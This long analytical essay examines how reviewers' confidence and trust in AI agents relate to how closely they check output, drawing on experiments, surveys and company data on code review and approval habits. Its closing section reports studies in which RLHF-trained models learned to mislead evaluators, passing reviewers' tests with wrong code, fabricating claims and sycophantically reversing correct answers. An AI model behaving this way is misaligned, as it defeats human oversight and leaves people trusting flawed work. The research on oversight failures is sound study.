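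For each task, they also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how each kind was related to the chance of reporting critical thinking, holding the other two constant.

| Confidence in | Coefficient per extra point | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | Halved |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | +0.26 | Up by 30% |
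| One's own ability to evaluate the AI's output | +0.31 | Up by 36% |

People reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. From that average, one more point of confidence in the AI would be associated with a rate of about 42%, and one more point of confidence in evaluating its output with a rate of about 66%. The evidence is weaker for the two kinds of self-confidence than for confidence in the AI, because both results are closer to the significance threshold.

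Of the three kinds of confidence, confidence in evaluating the AI's output is the closest to a reviewer's self-efficacy. It was associated with more critical thinking, which agrees with Prinzel and with Bandura. But it was not related to how much effort people thought evaluation took with AI, compared with working without it. People more confident in doing the task themselves reported more effort in evaluation, and people more confident in the AI reported less.

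These findings all rely on self-reports. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused finding a task easier with needing less critical thought, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. The researchers did not test whether confident participants were good at evaluation or caught more errors, and they state that they did not establish causation. A person who checks carefully may become confident because she has found many mistakes, and she may trust the AI less for the same reason.

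Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, give a further reason for caution. They asked 891 students in the United States and Türkiye a similar yes-or-no question about critical thinking. Students' opinion of their own thinking ability and their confidence in working with the AI were not directly related to their answers. Both were related to students' practical experience with AI, which was related to critical thinking only through how they divided the work and whether they reworked the AI's output. If that is right, confidence might help a reviewer only by leading her to adopt useful working habits. But this was also a survey at a single point in time, so the order of events is uncertain.

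### When both beliefs rise together

Experience with an AI system can raise both people's confidence in themselves and their trust in the system. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received an AI's advice for two of the events. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from that advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in the AI and, more weakly, in their own planning.

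The advice also made people's plans more complete, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer instead of 44%. But people who saw the advice included only 18% of the steps it left out, while those who planned alone included 25%. The advice seems to have replaced some of its readers' own thinking about what the event needed.

The added confidence can't have caused those omissions, because participants reported it after submitting their plans. On the last event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice earlier were no more confident than the others. People who began an event with more self-confidence supplied more of the missing steps, whether or not they had seen advice. So the experiment shows that contact with an AI can make people more confident in themselves and less thorough, but it doesn't show that the first effect causes the second.

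An AI's displayed confidence may have a longer-lasting effect. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people answered questions about other people's incomes alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, and then alone again. In one version, the AI's decision stood automatically and the person only supervised. Participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after they stopped using the AI, though feedback on accuracy weakened the effect. Under Bandura's theory, this would not be a mastery experience, because the participants had not succeeded at anything. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that self-confidence can encourage active checking, but becomes a problem when it comes from fluent output rather than evidence of competence.

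A progress display could have a similar double effect. If the developer's screen shows "no problems reported in 197 of 200", she could conclude that the agent writes good code and that she reviews it well. In Lee and Moray's model, equal rises in trust and self-confidence cancel out, so she should rely on the agent as much as before. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI 40% of the time when they had low self-confidence and a weak AI, and 30% of the time when they had high self-confidence and a strong one. Neither finding suggests that she would rely on the agent more, but both concern whether people choose their own answer or the machine's, not how much they check.

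For checking, the survey gives a less comfortable estimate. One more point on all three kinds of confidence would go with a small fall in critical thinking, from 59% to about 56%. If the display raised only her confidence in the agent and in her ability to evaluate its work, the figure would be about 50%. To offset one extra point of confidence in the agent, she would need more than two extra points of confidence in her evaluation. (These sums treat correlations as if they were effects, so they are only a rough guide.)

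The stopping model predicts a larger fall in checking for a reviewer who already checks. Suppose she at first expects 10% of changes to contain an error and believes that each check catches half of the errors, so she runs three checks. She runs two if she comes to expect errors in only 5% of changes, or if she comes to believe that each check catches 70% of errors. If the display changes both beliefs, she runs one.

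The agent has already written the code, so she is deciding how much to check it, not choosing between the agent's work and her own. Her trust and her self-efficacy therefore don't cancel out. Both lead her to check less, because trust makes her think there are fewer problems to find and self-efficacy makes her think she would have found them by now. A manager who surveyed her before and after might see both ratings rise by a point and, because the difference between them stayed the same, conclude that her reviewing had too, when she had stopped running two of her three checks.

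## What people do when they review AI output

The stopping model predicts that good news will lead a developer to drop checks she still needs, but its numbers are invented. Testing the prediction on real reviewers requires giving them AI output with known flaws, telling them how they are doing, and recording how confident they are and how much they check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Looks Fine to Me*.

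### An experiment with results halfway through

Thirty-six people who could program in Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that added up members' charges and refunds. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They had to run a set of automatic checks, and could move on only once the code passed. They couldn't see what the checks tested, and were told in the instructions that a pass did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

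In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed visibly, for example by returning an empty result, and the checks failed with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent error and the checks passed. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did three more tasks. The researchers varied the task order from person to person. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements, and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

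Participants found and fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 cases (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The second round has one fewer case because one person did nothing on the last task. Participants' average confidence on these tasks went from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Confidence was also a poor guide to who had succeeded. People gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent errors they failed to fix. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 among people who had fixed the error and 4.12 among people who had not. Seeing their results didn't widen this gap much, as the second-round averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

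Some errors were much harder to find than others. Only one person in 12 fixed the error in a room-booking task, where the agent's code merged classes that ran back to back. Nine in 12 fixed the error in a billing task. Average confidence was 4.08 for the room-booking task and 4.50 for the billing task, so people were only slightly less confident about the task that most of them failed.

People caught nearly twice as many silent errors without becoming more confident in their solutions. This weakens the case for improving reviews by raising confidence, but it doesn't directly test Bandura's theory. Participants rated how certain they were about a finished solution, and they could become more confident in their ability to find errors without becoming more certain of any particular answer. The average rating of 4.17 out of 5 also left little room for an increase.

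(Skill did make a difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is what Bandura's theory would suggest if using an agent often gives people practice at delegating work and very little at finding errors.)

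### Checking more and checking better

Nearly everyone did something beyond the required checks in both rounds, so more checking in the second round may not explain the improvement. The researchers therefore looked at what the extra checking could have revealed.

In the billing task, rerunning the example that came with the task is a generic check, and the faulty code may well pass it. Testing a cancelled charge is more relevant because the requirements mention cancellations, but the code handles those correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the error, because the balance should be zero and isn't. The participant then has to notice that the balance is wrong and fix the code.

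| Silent-error tasks in which the participant... | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did any checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence that exposed the error | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the error | 11 | 19 |
| fixed the error | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes two errors that people fixed without a targeted check, one of them by reading the code.)

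After allowing for differences between tasks, only the rises in recognising and fixing errors were statistically significant. In the first round, four of the 15 people who had produced evidence of the error did not realise what it meant. In the second round, only one of 20 made that mistake. If people in the second round had misunderstood their evidence as often as people in the first, they would have recognised about 15 errors instead of 19. So roughly half of the improvement came from producing better evidence and half from understanding it.

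A manager who counted how many reviewers did extra checks would have seen no change between the rounds, and activity logs could mislead her further. When participants fixed a silent error, they spent 62% of their time on the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which a keystroke log would record as idle time. Eye tracking might help settle the argument about complacency in the gauge experiments, but here general measures of eye movement did not reliably distinguish the tasks on which a person caught the error from those on which the same person missed it, and neither did heart rate or breathing.

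Time spent was a better guide to whether people recognised an error. On silent-error tasks, they spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognised the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must be a result of finding the error, because someone who discovers that the refunds are missing has to repair the code and test it again. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that people found errors because they looked for longer.

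People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The average was 4.14 when they caught the silent error and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent error and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But a person who generally gave high ratings did not check more than a person who generally gave low ones. If a developer reports that she was less thorough than usual this morning, her manager should probably listen, but he can't use the same question to rank his staff. (The ratings came after the task, so finding an error may have made people feel thorough.)

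### What the results between rounds may have done

The experiment can't show that feedback caused the improvement, because every participant received feedback. By the second round, participants had also completed three tasks, and that practice with the interface, the agent and the kinds of mistakes it made could explain the whole improvement.

Twenty-six of the 36 participants had failed to fix the silent error in the first round, so most presumably learned from the results that a solution they had felt sure of was wrong. One later said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. For that person, the results were evidence about the agent's code and the automatic checks as well as their own ability, whereas the developer's counter gives her no such evidence.

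Ten people got more positive feedback than the others because they had fixed the silent error in the first round. In Bandura's terms, they had a mastery experience and then had it confirmed. If their confidence rose while the others' fell, these changes could cancel out in the average for the whole group.

The visible failures were a second source of feedback. When a silent error came in the task right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people look harder, and that a single success may undo this. This would be a very fast version of the complacency in the gauge experiments, where people gradually learned from uneventful experience to look away.

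The researchers themselves call the result suggestive, and the numbers are too small to rely on. Six people did all 11 of the tasks in the second group, and two more fixes would have raised their rate from 9% to 27%. The contrast also depends mostly on how badly those six did. If visible failures made people more attentive, we'd expect them to fix far more of the silent errors that came right after a visible failure than of those that came before any visible failure in the same round. The difference was modest, at 50% against 39%, and it is hard to interpret because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

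### Confidence without accuracy

Participants in that experiment could run the code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller task, judging assertions, that depends almost entirely on reading and reasoning. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true, such as "this list contains no duplicates", and raises an error if it is false. Some researchers hope that people could review an AI's short assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program.

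Eighty-six Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each judged ten AI-written assertions about short functions. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but spotted only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

The programmers objected to 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. If they had guessed by tossing a coin, they would have objected to about half of each. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity, d′, was about 0.6, so they had some ability to tell good assertions from bad, though far less than the 1.7 in the earlier invented example. Their criterion, c, was about 0.3, which means they leaned towards accepting. Nine programmers in ten missed the same incorrect assertion, which was about a function that lists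 the items two lists have in common. The assertion failed only if an item appeared twice in the first list.

Programmers took 123 seconds on average to spot an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. When an assertion was correct, they took about as long whether they judged it correctly or not. Here too, they may have spent longer on the incorrect assertions they spotted partly because they had become suspicious. When ten other programmers did the task while thinking aloud, those who judged an assertion incorrect had usually worked through a case where it would fail, mostly to confirm a doubt they already had.

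Some of the assertions came with a plain-English explanation, but explanations did not improve accuracy, even when they were exactly right. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation, but more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). They also spent longer, about 112 seconds instead of 94. The developer could easily have the same experience with an agent's summary of a change. She might read the summary, compare it with the code, and feel that she understands both, but the extra effort would not make her more likely to notice what is missing.

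(The assertions mostly came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models by now, and the functions were simple enough to fit in an online survey. The exact percentages probably don't apply to current agents, whose mistakes may be rarer and of other kinds.)

A review screen can also raise confidence without helping people find errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an AI agent had found by browsing the web. Participants saw the usual log of the agent's actions for half the questions, and a new screen that also listed the task's requirements for the other half. The new screen marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and showed the total for each mark.

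This is the closest thing in these studies to the developer's counter, but it showed the agent's progress rather than the reviewer's. The marks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a green tick.

| | Usual log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
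| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants got 37 of 48 judgements right with the new screen and 35 of 48 with the usual log, a gain of only two. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, a hit rate of 54%, and missed the other 11. The whole gain came from how people judged the correct answers, as they objected to two with the usual log and none with the new screen. They were also a good deal more confident in the 11 wrong answers they accepted when they used the new screen.

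Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. But the study had only 12 participants, so the estimates are very uncertain and don't rule out that the new screen lowered confidence overall. A rise in confidence also doesn't show that participants thought better of their own ability, because they may simply have believed the ticks.

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers review coding agents' plans, both in the agents' usual format and on a screen that let them challenge individual assumptions. With the new screen, the developers reported more control over the work and spent longer reviewing. Feeling in control is not the same as self-efficacy, but the result suggests that people can feel more in control and also check for longer, at least when the screen gives them more to do.

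All of these sessions were short, and people's confidence might come to match their performance after months of practice. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Each survey included four maths problems, and people who used ChatGPT for a problem said whether they thought its answer was right and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 48% of submitted answers were right, but the share of people who thought ChatGPT's answer was right was 35 percentage points higher. The share who thought they could prove it lay between the two.

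The pattern is plausible, but the study gives little evidence about how confidence changes. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people joined or left between them, so a difference between surveys may only reflect who answered. The researchers ran no statistical tests. The question about belief went only to people who had used ChatGPT, whereas the accuracy figure came from the answers respondents submitted, so the gap may partly come from comparing different people. The same team's earlier report on the third survey, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), puts the largest gap at 81 points, more than twice as large as in this study. It also mentions that some participants had settled into habits of checking too little, so practice may not fix the problem.

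### Approval habits at work

Companies that make coding agents can follow far more people for far longer, but they rarely know which outputs contained errors. In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in over 40%.

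Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for moments when they need to step in. If so, experienced users might be checking better even though they approve more.

That may be right, but the two figures would probably move together anyway. A user who gets permission requests can object by refusing them. Once she turns the requests off, she can only object by interrupting while the agent is working. Suppose she used to refuse 6% of the agent's steps and interrupt 5%, and now refuses none and interrupts 9%. Her interruptions have nearly doubled, but her objections have fallen from 11% of steps to 9%. Many interruptions also aren't objections to the work. About a third were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent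 was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

(People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. They may have been more willing to let it run from the start.)

How often people approve also depends heavily on what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to perform an action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. But six of the ten developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line. This could be a sensible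 way to divide the effort, though the developer would look careless in a record of plan approvals alone.

An approval rate doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches flaws. Suppose 20 of the developer's 200 changes are flawed and she approves 180, or 90%. Her hit rate is 100% if she rejected the 20 flawed changes and zero if she rejected only sound ones. The 97% figure has the same problem, because most of the actions an agent asks to perform are probably harmless.

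A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a dangerous request, so researchers have to plant one to find out. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

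The company published these figures to support its decision to let an automated check replace most human approvals, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at catching dangerous commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a deleted file would do them no harm. The decline is hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through 50 requests before it appeared may have been the people who clicked fastest from the start. Still, 13.6% is a very low hit rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and the decline is what we'd expect if people stop reading requests after seeing many harmless ones.

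The testers didn't need to feel skilled to behave this way. Pressing "yes" 50 times provides little mastery experience, and a person could do it out of boredom.

### Approvals and comments over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews consisted only of comments. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

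In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after repeated good experiences. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approvals rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.56.

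But that correlation could arise without any change in how closely people read. If the agents' code improved during 2025, equally careful reviewers would find fewer problems, so they would approve more changes and comment less. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They did find that approvals rose more with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, which suggests that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But reviewers might also learn from experience which of an agent's oddities are harmless, and so make fewer unnecessary objections.

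Workload is another possible reason for less scrutiny, and one mid-sized software company offers an especially clear example. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company had roughly met its target.

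The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

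The share of changes with a written human comment nearly halved, but their number must have risen by roughly two-thirds, because the total number of changes had tripled. The median reviewer went on commenting on about three changes a month while approving about twice as many without a comment, so reviewers were doing more in total but less per change. The fall in the share resembles the decline that Yu and colleagues describe, but it could have happened without reviewers becoming any more confident in themselves or in the AI, simply because there was too much code to read.

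Nor did reviewers wave AI-written code through more readily than other code. After the target was announced, changes that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They were just as likely to get a human review. (As with rounds of review, more comments need not mean more careful reading.)

Review rates in public projects also depend on who makes the changes. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use in projects run by AI developers and other organisations. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, which suggests that some very prolific contributors accounted for it.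 In *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, most of the changes that people made with AI closed without explicit review. Projects may have decided that certain changes don't need review, so this doesn't show that any reviewer had become careless.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, although we might expect it to rise if less reading lets more errors through. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say that it can't rule out slower or less visible damage. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and some faults may go unnoticed for a long time. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, although the researchers found no sign of extra repairs in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

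Even a perfect record of the faults that get through review would not measure how closely reviewers check, because the number also depends on how good the code was to begin with. Suppose an agent makes ten flawed changes in every 100, and the developer catches six, so four get through. A better version of the agent then makes only five, but she has stopped reading closely and catches one, so four still get through. The company would see the same number of faults, although the share she caught had fallen from 60% to 20%.

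## Where reviewing AI output differs from the cases the theories were tested on

A developer might never find out that her hit rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. People in Bandura's snake experiments could not be wrong about themselves in that way, because they knew whether they had held the boa constrictor or backed away. People in the gauge experiments could miss a fault without ever learning of it, but they knew what a fault looked like. A reviewer of AI output often knows neither whether she has succeeded nor what a fault looks like, and the system she reviews can change in ways that a snake or a gauge does not. Some, but not all, of these differences make it more likely that rising confidence will reduce her checking.

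### Missed errors look like successes

In Bandura's theory, failures lower self-efficacy, but an error can't lower a developer's self-efficacy if she doesn't know about it. If she approves a flawed change without noticing the flaw, she sees the approval as another good decision.

The bad news does often arrive, but late. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 developers, nearly all of whom (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. For 78.5%, this had happened more than once or twice. Yet only 25% said that they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. (More experienced respondents tended to read more carefully, so years of late bad news may teach people something. Or perhaps careful people stay in the job longer.)

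Finding an error may not feel like a success either. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students judged an AI's output 962 times and rated their confidence in each evaluation. Under Bandura's theory, catching a flaw is a mastery experience, but these students were 0.43 points less confident when they noticed minor flaws than when they found none. They judged 82% of the outputs perfect, so most of their evaluations were the kind that went with higher confidence.

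Those ratings measure confidence in single evaluations, not in general ability, and someone who has found one flaw has good reason to suspect another. Students also reported five major errors, and their confidence in those cases averaged 4.6 out of 5. Finding an unmistakable error might feel more like a success, but five cases are too few to tell.

The developer doesn't see the errors she misses, so her confidence can outgrow her ability. If it does, it is more likely to make her check less. The evidence for this is indirect. Schmidt and DeShon found that higher confidence preceded worse performance when people couldn't tell how well they were doing, but their participants weren't reviewing AI output.

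### Shared credit

Bandura's rule is that people gain less self-efficacy from a success they credit to outside help. When a new feature works, much of the credit belongs to the agent that wrote it, so a run of good releases should do little to raise the developer's belief in her own ability. This seems to give her some protection against overconfidence.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, found a similar pattern among writers. They had 302 people write a short essay with a language model's help, and regularly asked them how confident they were that they could finish it alone (their self-efficacy). Self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.12 points per exchange on a seven-point scale, while trust in the model rose by 0.11. By the end, 27.5% of the writers had lost at least two points of self-efficacy, and only 4% had gained as much.

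Writers who ended up less confident asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose confidence held steady. Writers who lost confidence and then recovered it asked for feedback on their drafts more often than those who ended up less confident. Asking for feedback may have let them credit more of the work to themselves, or they may have asked for it because they already felt more capable. Nobody wrote without AI, so part of the overall fall in confidence may reflect how hard the essay was.

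People sometimes credit themselves even when an AI helped. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, an AI's advice slightly raised people's confidence in their own planning. A reviewer also differs from a writer, because a developer who finds a bug without help can take all the credit for finding it. She is unsure whom to credit only when a release goes smoothly.

If a reviewer credits the agent for the progress she is shown, that progress is less likely to raise her self-efficacy and thereby reduce her checking. But it will probably raise her trust in the agent, which also reduces her checking in the stopping model. The essay study is evidence that people can lose confidence in themselves while gaining trust in a machine. The further claim that this affects how closely a reviewer checks rests only on argument.

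### Errors that take expertise to find

Anyone who sees a gauge's pointer leave the middle of the scale knows that something is wrong. Some AI output is just as easy to check. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, calls such checks "bounded". Suppose an AI reports that v = (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that its eigenvalue is 3. This means that multiplying v by A makes it three times as long without turning it. A student who could never have found v can confirm it in one line:

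Av = (2×1 + 1×1, 1×1 + 2×1) = (3, 3) = 3v.

Other checks are "unbounded" because the reviewer has nothing to substitute the answer into. One of Osano's examples is the choice between two models of population growth. A population P might grow exponentially, with dP/dt = rP, or it might grow logistically, with dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K), and level off at K. While P is far below K, the two models give almost the same numbers. An AI's exponential model can therefore fit all the data so far and be badly wrong about the next decade, and a reviewer has to understand what limits the population to object.

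Osano argues that an unbounded check takes about as much skill as producing the answer, and often more, because spotting a plausible mistake is harder than avoiding one. Osano did not test this, but *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. Human experts often had to work through the solution in detail themselves before they could spot the error in a long chain of AI reasoning. In code, a developer can easily check that a function returns a list in the right order, but it is much harder to check whether the agent chose the right rule for who gets a refund.

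Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a proof assistant checks a mathematical proof mechanically, so nobody has to rely on an AI's opinion of it. Someone still has to judge whether the proved theorem is the one they wanted. Most work has no such tool, and reviewers may also lack the records they need. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

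The reviewer may also be worse at the work than the system. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that the agent was right and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

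*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. An audit of 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, found 98 on which the AI's answer had been marked wrong. It traced 86 of these to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and only eight to the model.

When an AI system is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer's disagreement is weak evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose an agent gets 98% of a set of problems right and an expert working alone gets 90%. If their mistakes are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on about 12% of the problems, and the agent will be wrong in only about one in six of those disagreements. A very confident expert might overrule the agent every time and usually be mistaken. If she learned the results, she would have good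 reason to doubt herself, and might then also accept the agent's answer when it is wrong.

Whether a confident reviewer of AI output checks less probably depends on whether she realises how hard the check is. In Salomon's research, confident children put more effort into material they considered difficult. A confident developer who sees that the refund rule needs real thought may likewise examine it closely. But if the code passes a few easy tests, she may also become confident about behaviour those tests don't cover. The effort required for the harder check gives her another reason to avoid it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort.

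Lost scrutiny matters less when the developer could not have recognised an error even after an hour of reading. In that case, she loses nothing by reading for ten minutes instead.

### A system that keeps changing

An AI agent's behavior may change from one month to the next, while a corn snake's stays much the same. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that people learn over time when to trust a system and where it is weak, and that an update can make this knowledge out of date without their knowing. A doctor treating an emergency might have access to the notes on an update but no time to read them.

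An update to an agent can reduce the number of errors it makes but increase the number that get past review. Suppose the old version puts errors in 20 of 200 changes, and the developer has learned to catch 90% of them with a single check, so two get through. The new version makes only ten errors, but they are subtler and the same check catches 40% of them, so six get through. The developer's confidence in her check was justified with the old version, and she still checks the same way.

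The results on the physics problems suggest that stronger systems leave subtler errors. Chandra and colleagues report that some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. Two of those models, for example, used formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four. Claude Opus 5.5, which came second, made a mistake that was easier to overlook. It took its starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the question.

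Systems with similar scores can also make different mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers by policy topic. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but they did not all choose the same topic for 24.3% of the questions. When Yorke reran one set-up unchanged, any two runs differed on about 3% of the questions.

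Switching to another company's model can make a bigger difference. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents attempted 50 tasks five times each. Llama 4 submitted a wrong solution all five times on 33 tasks, GPT-5 on 19 and Gemini on four. Agents that failed this way tended to produce the same wrong fix each time. A developer who reran the agent and got the same fix might take that as confirmation that the fix was correct.

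People may not adjust their trust when a system changes. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent's moves in a simple grid game and then judge whether its updated version was better. The researchers had told participants that an update could make the agent worse, but they still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. The study also cites earlier work in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it less accurate.

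In the gauge experiments, people monitored the automation well when its reliability kept changing, so an agent whose updates cause visible failures every few weeks might keep the developer alert. Changes she doesn't notice are more worrying, because she will keep checking as much as suited the old version. Good evidence shows that different systems make different errors, but the claim that reviewers fail to adjust to them rests mostly on argument and results from a grid game.

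### Errors that win approval

A language model's faults can become harder to notice because people keep accepting its answers, if its developers train it on human approval, whereas a gauge's faults do not change with operators' acceptance of its readings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that would rate highly. If people approve some wrong answers, the training rewards those too.

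In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people judged the output of two models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models were small even for 2024. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten to judge a computer program, and they didn't know whether it was produced before or after RLHF. In one version of the passage task, they approved 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after. For programs, approval of wrong answers rose by 18 percentage points. The models had barely improved at either task.

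The programming result is especially relevant to the developer. People checked programs mainly with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' own tests but were still partly wrong. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

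Later work has found related problems and a partial remedy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric and unverified claims in a simulated marketplace. In *RLHS* (2025), researchers trained models on what people would think of advice once they knew how it had turned out. The 200 participants in a study were slightly less satisfied with these models at first, but more satisfied once they learned the results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) covers a more extreme case, in which models were rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, a model went from making up about one claim per game to more than six.

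Questioning an agent may not help, because people can also approve of an agent that agrees with them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may change its answer when a person questions it, even if the answer was right. Suppose the developer asks whether line 212 is correct, and the agent apologises and rewrites it. She may believe she has caught an error when the original line was fine. This would feel like a mastery experience, and she could have another whenever she liked by questioning another line.

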